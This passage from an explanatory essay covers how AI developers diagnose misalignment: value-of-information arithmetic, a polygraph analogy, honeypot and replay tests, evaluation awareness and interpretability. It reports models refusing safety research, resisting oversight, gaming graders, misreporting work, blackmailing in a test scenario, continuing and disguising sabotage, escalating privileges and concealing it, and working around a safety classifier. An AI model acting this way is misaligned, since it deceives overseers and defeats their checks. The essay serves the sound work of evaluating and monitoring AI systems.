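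The thresholds also treat sensitivity and the false-positive rate as fixed, but many tests produce a score, and both rates depend on the cut-off chosen for a flag. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the best cut-off depends on how probable the disease was before the test, and that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little.

The same mistake would undervalue a diagnosis of an AI model. Suppose the 70% test produces a suspicion score, and a lower cut-off would catch 90% of misaligned models but flag 30% of aligned ones. Moving to the lower cut-off raises the test's value slightly, from 7.6 to 8.4. Using both cut-offs on the same scores raises it to 12.4, because the developer can withhold models that score above the higher cut-off, put heavy safeguards on those in the middle, and use light safeguards for those below the lower one. An investigator who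 reports only "misaligned" or "no evidence of misalignment" may therefore lose much of the test's value.

### What raises and lowers the value

Better safeguards usually make a diagnosis less valuable. Suppose the developer improves its heavy safeguards so that a misaligned model does only 20 of damage instead of 200. The expected loss under heavy safeguards falls from 40 to 22. Withholding a model known to be misaligned is no longer worthwhile, because deploying it under heavy safeguards would bring a total loss of only 40. The value of perfect information therefore falls from 34 to 18. The 16 that came from catching misaligned models is gone, and the remaining 18 comes from avoiding the burden of heavy safeguards on aligned models.

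Imperfect tests lose even more. The value of the 90% test falls from 19.2 to 6.6, and the 70% test becomes worthless because the developer would use heavy safeguards whatever the result. So the benefits of the two investments don't add up. The better safeguards alone reduce the expected loss of 40 by 18, and the 90% test alone reduces it by 19.2, but together they reduce it by only 24.6.

An exception is when the developer isn't already using the heavy safeguards. If the chance of misalignment were 1%, the developer would use light safeguards, and improving the heavy ones would give it a better response to learning that the system is misaligned. The value of perfect information would then rise, though only from 9.4 to 9.6.

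Telling two motives apart is worth something only if they call for different responses. Suppose the 10% chance of misalignment consists of a 5% chance that the model is power-seeking and a 5% chance that it is score-seeking. If the developer would withhold the model in either case, it gains nothing by learning which motive is present. Now suppose that retraining costs 30 and cures a score-seeking model but leaves a power-seeking one as dangerous as before. A clairvoyant who could identify the motive would let the developer retrain a score-seeking model and withhold a power-seeking one. That information would be worth 35.5, compared with 34 for learning only whether the model was misaligned. The extra 1.5 may not justify much investigation, even if researchers would find the distinction interesting.

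Two tests can be worth more together than their separate values added up. Howard found this in his bidding problem, where knowing both the costs and the rivals' bid was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. In the AI example, two 70% tests whose errors are unrelated are together worth about 15.3, a little over twice the 7.6 that each is worth alone. If a model passes both, its chance of being misaligned is 1.2%, which is low enough for light safeguards, and neither test could establish this by itself. The extra value depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If both tests miss exactly the same misaligned models and wrongly flag the same aligned ones, the second adds nothing.

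A test that costs too much to develop for one model can be worth developing if it works on many. Howard thought his reasoning applied equally to setting up a research laboratory and to testing light bulbs. Suppose the 90% test costs 100 to develop and 1 to run. For one model this is a bad investment, since even perfect information is worth only 34. But each use gains 18.2 after the running cost, so the test recovers its development cost by the sixth model, provided that the later models resemble the first and the test keeps working on them. Reuse is also risky, because if the test misses a kind of misalignment in one model, it may miss it in all of them.

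The developer also has to subtract the cost of each investigation. Delay reduces the value further, by an amount that depends on how the developer uses the model in the meantime. Suppose the 90% test takes a tenth of the period in the example, and that losses build up evenly over time. If the developer withholds the model during the test, the value of the test falls from 19.2 to about 15.3. If it uses the model behind heavy safeguards instead, the value falls only to about 17.3. Decent safeguards therefore reduce the loss from a slow diagnosis, though they also reduce what the developer can gain from it.

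### When misalignment is rare

The rarer misalignment is, the larger the share of a test's flags that will be false alarms. Polygraph screening shows how severe this problem can be. A polygraph records a person's heart rate and other bodily responses while they answer questions, and an examiner infers from these whether they are lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether US agencies should use polygraphs to screen their staff for spies. The evidence suggested that polygraph tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, do much better than chance on people who haven't been trained to beat them. Screening is harder because the questions are vaguer and almost nobody tested is a spy.

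The Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and assumed that the polygraph was more accurate than the research supports. If examiners set the cut-off to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. Only about one in 200 of the people who failed would be a spy. If they set a much stricter cut-off for failing someone, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

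The proportion of correct answers is a poor way to judge a test for something rare. The stricter cut-off gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but an examiner who passed everyone without testing anyone would be right 99.9% of the time.

The same polygraph would look far more useful in a police station. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, the National Research Council calculated, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cut-off. The Council found that the base rate, the share of people tested who really are guilty, affects the number of false alarms for each correct one far more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of cut-off does. An appendix, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, gives the figures for a polygraph of the same assumed accuracy, set to catch 80% of guilty people:

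| Share of people tested who are guilty | False alarms per guilty person caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 |

A developer that has reason to suspect a particular model is in much the same position as the police. At the invented example's rate of 10%, two false alarms for each misaligned model would be tolerable. But a developer that searches all its records for signs of a bad motive is more like the agency looking for spies. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents. Even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 48,000 false alarms.

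False alarms matter less if a cheap and accurate second check can identify them. The Council noted that doctors screening for a rare condition usually have either a far better first test or a more accurate follow-up. It found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not to dismissal. An agency can also raise the base rate by testing fewer people. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* records that the department's programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07, and discusses whether the programme focused on the right number of people in the most sensitive positions.

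The polygraph may be useful in ways this arithmetic leaves out. The Council thought screening could deter spies and prompt confessions if people believed it worked, whether or not it did. But it warned that officials who trusted the polygraph too much might relax other security measures. In the invented example, this would mean dropping the heavy safeguards after a pass on a test that wasn't sensitive enough to justify doing so.

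### Where the calculation strains

The most obvious weakness is the 10%, because nobody has a long record of comparable AI models with known motives to calculate it from. *Decision Theory* distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where a person can judge them from the evidence, and from ignorance, where nothing is known about the possible states of the world. It uses "ambiguity" for partial ignorance of the probabilities. A developer guessing at its model's motives probably faces something close to ambiguity, and writing down "10%" doesn't give it any more evidence.

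The developer can at least check how much the decision depends on the guess. In the example, heavy safeguards are the best choice without a test if the chance of misalignment is anywhere between 2.5% and 20%, so colleagues who put it at 5% and 15% can agree on what to do. They will also roughly agree on the value of the 90% test, which is 16.6 if the chance is 5% and 25.6 if it is 20%. But someone who puts the chance at 1% would use light safeguards and value the test at only about 5. Arguing about the probability with this person is worthwhile because the answer affects which safeguards to use and how much the test is worth.

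Extreme losses can make an imperfect test much less valuable. Suppose a misaligned model behind light safeguards would do a million units of damage instead of 1,000. If nothing else changes, perfect information is still worth 34, but the value of the 90% test falls from 19.2 to 10.8, because the 1.2% chance of disaster that remains after a pass is far too high to justify light safeguards. Now suppose the damage despite heavy safeguards rises in proportion, to 200,000. The developer should then withhold the model whatever the 90% test shows, so the test is worth nothing, although perfect information is now worth 54.

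When the stakes are this high, the calculated value of a diagnosis depends almost entirely on tiny probabilities and enormous losses, neither of which the developer can estimate with much confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises a more basic objection, that expected-value reasoning may give implausible weight to small chances of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone who accepts this objection needs a different rule for such cases, because a more precise estimate of the test's sensitivity would not answer it.

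The calculation also assumes that the subject doesn't react to the test. That is true of a malaria parasite, but a spy might change his behaviour to avoid detection. The National Research Council was concerned that the people most able to defeat a polygraph would be serious security threats, who have the strongest reasons to try. An AI model may likewise recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Researchers who measure a test's sensitivity on models that don't do this could then greatly overestimate its sensitivity for the models that worry them most.

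In the invented example, suppose the developer believes that its test has 90% sensitivity, but half of the misaligned models it would otherwise have caught recognise the test and pass, so the true sensitivity is 45%. If the developer knew this, it would keep the heavy safeguards on after a pass, and the test would still be worth 3.6. If it didn't know, it would switch to light safeguards after a pass, and its expected loss would be 63.1, compared with 40 for using heavy safeguards without running any test.

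## Testing how a model tends to behave

Developers who want evidence about a model's motives usually begin with propensity tests, because these need little more than the model and somewhere to run it. The tester gives the model a job, leaves it a chance to misbehave, and counts how often it does. The resulting percentage depends partly on the model's character, but also on how the tester built the test and whether the model recognised it as one.

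### From scenario to rate

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether its next model would cheat in similar circumstances. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test uses some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic collection of capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI also planted a second flag as bait, known as a honeypot, in nearby infrastructure that is easier to break into but that the agent has no authority to attack. The grader fails any run in which the agent mounts a substantial attack on the bait. With both models on their highest reasoning setting, this happened in 55.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and none of GPT-6 Astra's. Astra captured the real flag in only 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed at the task without cheating.

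Small changes to a scenario can greatly change how often a behavior occurs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Each figure therefore reflects the instructions as well as Astra's tendency to attack outsiders.

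The grader is usually another language model that reads the transcript, and it makes mistakes. In one of UK AISI's earlier studies, a grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people who read a sample of those runs found only false alarms. When the behaviour is rare, most flags may be errors, as with polygraph screening for spies.

A model can also pass every test and still misbehave many times in use. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent runs without a failure. If it then handles a million tasks of the same kind, it will misbehave about 10,000 times.

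### Fixed tests, auditing agents and replays

OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment covers fixed tests, AI agents that search for misbehaviour, and observation of real use, which includes replaying past conversations with a new model.

A fixed test gives every model the same tasks, so it is good for comparing models and for noticing when an old problem has returned. One of OpenAI's fixed tests starts just after an agent has met a barrier, such as an access-denied message, and measures how often the agent looks for a way round it. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. However, developers often write fixed tests after discovering a failure, so the tests cover known problems. A setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next, which is better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that exist only to provoke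 it.

An auditing agent plays the user, invents the tools' output, and adapts to what the model under test does. If the model refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. OpenAI's auditors have found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs, because the auditor used a lot of computing power to look for it.

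When an auditor can rewind a conversation, the result depends on how the tester counts the different versions. Suppose the auditor tries three versions and the model misbehaves only in the second. The run is clean if the tester counts only the last version, a failure if the tester counts any version, and scores one third if the tester averages all three. UK AISI calculates all three figures separately, so a reader comparing two of its rates has to check that both were calculated the same way.

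Replay starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and graded that reply. Because the conversations are a representative sample of past use, the model's failure rate on them forecasts its failure rate after release, and the developer can later check the forecast.

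These forecasts were useful but uneven. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the previous one. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one.

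Agents are harder to replay because a tester can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to find out whether it will damage them, so another model has to imitate the tools. When this simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code and other aids, a judge comparing a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, the figure was 11.6%.

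OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks this way before it released Astra. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

Replay reveals little about very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a million of them, and old conversations may not give a new model a chance to use its new abilities. Developers also hold the best data. When Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. An outside researcher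 could therefore still get a rough estimate for chat, but nobody has shown that this works for agents.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their external safety filters so that the results would reflect the models themselves.

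An auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained only to be helpful, did most of the work. It started from 250 written prompts. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also graded the transcripts, almost always with no indication of which model had produced them.

Anthropic found none of its own or OpenAI's models to be egregiously misaligned, and o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic (agreeing with or praising users too much). In the worst cases, models encouraged users who seemed to be delusional. But o3 inappropriately refused requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate scenario that gave the model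 a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had modified the scenario for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with the others.

Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend heavily on what a fairly arbitrary set of 250 prompts led the auditor to look for. OpenAI's models also had to use tools through software Anthropic built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. The ranking of the models also depended partly on the auditor. When a different agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, o3 no longer looked better than the Claude 4 models.

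The exercise was least informative about strategic deception and self-preservation, the behaviors that matter most for coherent misalignment. Anthropic included scenarios meant to draw out both, but the auditor often failed to set them up properly, and the grader had trouble working out the consequences of the model's actions. Anthropic saw little that worried it in those transcripts and published no numbers for them.

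OpenAI similarly cautioned readers not to take the results from its half of the exercise as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. It had designed its test environments to be difficult.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

UK AISI has concentrated on the threat that a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company might sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) build each scenario from four parts: the aim of the research, the model's task, whether the research would change the model itself or a different one, and whether the model works alone or with a user. They change one part at a time to see what affects the model's behaviour.

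Tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 found no sabotage. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to take part, mostly because of the aim of the research. For example, they often objected to work that would reduce a model's autonomy. Refusing is less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows about it, but it may reveal a preference that the sabotage rate of zero doesn't show.

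UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round of testing, which covered 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. Again, no model sabotaged the research of its own accord, and the two most recent, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. In a harder test, UK AISI had a different model begin an act of sabotage, cut the record off partway through, and presented the partial record to the model being tested as its own history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

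When Mythos Preview continued, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. It also regards this test as less direct evidence than the one without a planted history, because a model may never encounter such a history in real work. But this could happen if several models shared a project, and it would then be better for the model to report the problem than to carry on.

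UK AISI cautions that it tried a limited number of scenarios. Souly and colleagues add that a model inclined to sabotage might do it only when highly confident of not being caught, or after some other trigger. Astra has since passed the test without a planted history too, although Transformer quotes an OpenAI researcher who was "very worried" that it was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. UK AISI also cautions that all four of the newer Claude models, when asked, could reliably tell its scenarios from real use, a caveat that applies to nearly every propensity test.

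### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early case from 2024, in which Claude 3 Opus was searching a text for information and remarked, unprompted, that an out-of-place sentence was probably a test.

Testers can look for spoken awareness by searching a model's chain of thought and replies for remarks about being tested. They can also ask the model directly. UK AISI shows a model two transcripts and asks which is more likely to come from a test, or asks at the end of a conversation whether it was a test. A broader measure counts all reasoning about graders and oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

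Williams and colleagues applied measures of all three kinds to GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real use | Replays | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

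On all three measures, the replays resembled real use far more closely than the purpose-built alignment tests did. (The 5% of real conversations that the model mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.)

The table also shows that a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. When asked about transcripts from the purpose-built mathematics tests, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.9% of them as tests, but while solving the problems it never wrote that its alignment was being tested. This is unsurprising, since a model has little reason to comment on that during a mathematics exam. But a model could be equally silent in an alignment test, and a tester who searched only its written reasoning would conclude that it had not noticed the test. Asking the model can lead to the opposite error, because a model that identifies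 a test when asked may not have considered the possibility while it was working.

Souly and colleagues found that the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5, but was slightly better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked. Without reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. Someone who looked only at these rates would have thought that the problem was shrinking.

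More realistic simulation helps, up to a point. UK AISI copied the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. When it ran ordinary coding tasks in this copy, the best model could tell them from real sessions only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios still stood out, probably because of the task itself, since few people ask a model to reduce its successor's self-preservation. The model's behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to its behaviour in real work if the same request would make it just as suspicious there.

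Evaluation awareness can also grow without anyone training for it, as it did when it rose from 2% to 20.6% during o3's capability training. Apollo Research and OpenAI first reported this rise in September 2025, and OpenAI later examined it more closely. On capability tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested stayed at zero, so it had not simply started writing this everywhere. The model was also not just reasoning at greater length, since in one test where reasoning about oversight increased steadily, the amount it wrote stayed roughly constant.

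The incentive seems to affect how much a model reasons about evaluation. In another test, the model learns that scoring too high on a set of questions will block its deployment. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training in this version, but not when OpenAI changed the rule so that scoring too low would block deployment. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the habit. In the original version, metagaming rose from 23.5% of runs at the end of capability training to 54.5% in the released o3, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

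The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, which makes it harder to count how often it mentions that it might be graded. The researchers noticed this shift only after reading many transcripts by hand.

### Awareness can make a model look better or worse

Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect models to behave better when they notice a test, and some do. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3's remarks about being tested causally affected how often it misbehaved. Google DeepMind cites evidence that Claude misbehaves less when it says it is being tested, and more when researchers alter its internal activity to make it say this less often.

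Google DeepMind's model, Gemini, doesn't always follow this pattern. Google DeepMind researchers studied 400 runs of office tasks in which meeting a target conflicted with acting ethically, 60 runs of a number-guessing game in which the model could cheat by opening the file with the answer, and 100 runs of a blackmail scenario. A grader read Gemini's full reasoning and noted whether Gemini clearly regarded the situation as artificial. In the runs where it did, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

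Gemini's behavior depended on the kind of artificial situation it thought it was in. It behaved unethically less often than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a harmless simulation. In one run it described the blackmail scenario as a classic puzzle setup, with blackmail as the solution.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that these beliefs cause the behaviour. Gemini might decide to cheat first and call the scenario a puzzle afterwards. They think this is unlikely to be a deliberate excuse, because the tests grade what the model does, so an excuse in its private reasoning wouldn't help it pass. Either way, a tester can't assume that a high rate of misbehaviour in a test is an upper or a lower limit on the rate in real use.

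In December 2026, OpenAI also reported that models that do a lot of metagaming respect warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Its experiments suggest that this is partly due to how the models interpret the test's purpose, which fits the Gemini results.

OpenAI argues that the tests still ranked the models usefully, since models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production. This is a reasonable defence of using the tests to choose between models, because a test that doubles every model's rate of misbehaviour still ranks the safest model first. But the ranking could be wrong if one model recognises the test much more often than another, which may happen when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor.

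In the replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown any sign of awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't account for the difference. This check can't exclude runs in which a model noticed the simulation but didn't mention it.

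### Why a rate is not a motive

Even if no model could recognise a test, several motives could explain the rate of misbehaviour in it, just as they could explain a single case of a model deleting a monitor. Astra looked for a way round a barrier in 19% of runs, and indifference, score-seeking, power-seeking or a misreading of the warning could each have led it to do so.

A tester can learn more by changing the conditions of a test than by repeating it. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 times with an explanation of the harm inaccurate data would do. At the original rate, Astra would have falsified labels in about 34 of these runs, but it did so in none. This suggests that Astra's behaviour depends on what it is told about the consequences. It might have cared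 about the harm or taken the explanation as a hint about what the tester wanted.

A rate of zero is just as ambiguous. A model that respects boundaries will leave the honeypot alone, and so will a score-seeking model that suspects a trap. A deceptive model with a long-term goal has an especially strong reason to pass, because failing could lead the developer to retrain or withhold it.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass 99.9% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If a misaligned model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.6%.

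Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, was not reassured when several specific misbehaviours fell from high rates in Sol to almost zero in Astra. Transformer quotes his view that this looks like "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives". OpenAI partly answers this in its system card, where it says that it did not build honeypots into Astra's training to prepare the model for this test, and that it wrote some of the other tests after training had finished. Astra's training did penalise cheating on other tasks, so the result is some evidence that what the model learned carried over to a new situation. It is less clear whether the model learned not to cheat or learned that an easy opportunity to cheat is probably a trap.

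### What a low rate supports

Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for strategic deception and sabotage in six environments. It had three days, and could read the model's chain of thought for two of those days. The rates of misbehaviour were low. On the data-labelling task, Astra made 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, compared with 36 in 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra said that it was being evaluated. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. Given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

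Apollo's caveat is about the reasons for the behaviour, and a low rate is still evidence about the behaviour itself. If Astra had cheated whenever it saw an opportunity, as a careless or openly score-seeking model might, these tests would probably have detected it, as they did with Sol. The low rate therefore makes that kind of misalignment less likely. The low rate and the replays also support a forecast that Astra will overstep its instructions less often than Sol in everyday work that resembles the tests.

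Given this low rate, the developer might be justified in asking users to approve fewer routine actions, but not in removing a network barrier meant to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model would probably have produced the same rate.

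## Looking for motives inside the model

An honest model and a deceptive one can produce the same test results, so developers also look for evidence in the computation behind the behaviour. Interpretability methods analyse a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next token. Developers can record all of these numbers, but interpreting them is hard because an activation represents more concepts than it has numbers, so a single number rarely stands for a single concept.

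### What each method reads and what it outputs

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few of them. Researchers call each pattern a feature and name it based on the texts in which it is most active. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a sparse autoencoder that read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. For each token, it output the active features and how strongly each was active. A name such as "strategic manipulation" is the researchers' summary of the texts that activate a feature, so it may be too broad or slightly wrong. The dictionary may also lack a feature for what an investigator is looking for.

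A linear probe starts from the concept instead. To detect lies, a researcher collects texts labelled honest or dishonest, records the model's activations on each, and fits a formula:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), and b is a constant. The output is a score between 0 and 1 that takes very little computing power to calculate. But the probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of texts, which may be something other than lying.

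Steering tests whether a pattern affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. Researchers add the pattern to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model runs and see what changes. Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview did something destructive, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. It cut each record off just before the destructive action and had the model continue. Adding patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act more destructively. Patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

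In another session, the model had searched for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When researchers subtracted this feature, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. When they strongly amplified it, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to go on. Anthropic thinks the feature represents the action but also carries a negative connotation. An investigator who took an active "risky code" feature as a sign that the model wanted to take risks could therefore get its effect backwards.

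The newest of these methods puts activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as follows:

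Share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. To check that the descriptions reflected something the model used, they took one suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

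This training does not require the descriptions to be true. In one case the verbalizer quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers can catch such inventions by checking the original text, but have no similar check for a false claim about the model's reasoning. They therefore look for themes that recur across many tokens and try to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads.

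### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used all of these methods on early versions of Mythos Preview before announcing the model in April 2026. It periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a worrying feature was unusually active. It then discarded cases where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and had people review the worst remaining cases. Some of the most revealing episodes came from internal coding sessions.

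In one session the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to gain privileges it was not supposed to have, and arranged for the change to remove itself afterwards. It wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The model's written output also gave some sign of concealment, since it had earlier called its approach "sneaky".

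In a second session, Anthropic told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model ran a search that was too broad, and it returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active while the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the answer without disclosing how it got it, and openly reasoned about how to make its result look less suspicious.

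Two episodes from training left less trace in the written text. In one, the model used macros after being told not to, then added a marker falsely indicating that it had complied. In the other, it deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and didn't mention this in its report. The model never wrote about a grader in either episode, but the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly referred to one, on about 10% of tokens in the second episode.

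These findings make it less likely that the model made an innocent mistake, because several methods indicated that it represented its action as a violation, or as something to conceal, while it acted. In the database case, they also distinguished the model's accidental discovery from its later concealment, and the two call for different remedies. The developer could prevent such discoveries by restricting access to the records, but that would not change the model's willingness to hide what it had seen.

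However, an active feature doesn't always mean that the model regards its action as wrong. When a safety classifier blocked an early version from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a workaround, and features for evasion and policy violation were active. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Anthropic also didn't test whether the hidden references to graders affected what the model did.

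The episodes are weak evidence of lasting goals. A model could represent concealment for a few minutes because concealment helps it finish a task, or because it serves a goal that the model also pursues elsewhere. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that the model was trying to solve the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. To establish coherent misalignment, researchers would have to find the same goal affecting the model's behaviour across many unrelated tasks.

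Some of Anthropic's other results are evidence against a single hidden goal. Anthropic had both the pretrained model and the fully trained one continue transcripts from just before a misaligned action. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness were more common in the fully trained model, while concealment and destructive actions were slightly less common. Anthropic couldn't trace these changes to any general mechanism inside the model, but it could sometimes trace them to training data that had rewarded very similar behaviour. This looks more like a set of learned habits, although failing to find a general mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic also reports that it has not seen the cover-ups in the final version.

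### Noticing a test without mentioning it

The same methods help with a problem in propensity testing, where a model may recognise a test but not say so. The verbalizer indicated some unspoken awareness of being tested in about 29% of the conversations in Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos Preview. In ordinary internal coding sessions, it did so in only seven of about 2,700 replies. This contrast is reassuring about the method, because a verbalizer that invented suspicions at random would have found them in both places. (Some of the audits involved much higher stakes than the coding sessions, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

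Anthropic then suppressed patterns associated with tests and monitoring in an early version of the model and repeated the audits. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mostly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, so the model's good results on those three did not seem to depend much on noticing the test. The check is only partial, because researchers can't be sure they suppressed all of the model's awareness of being tested, and suppressing the patterns more strongly would have made its output degenerate.

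### Why these methods may miss a deceptive model

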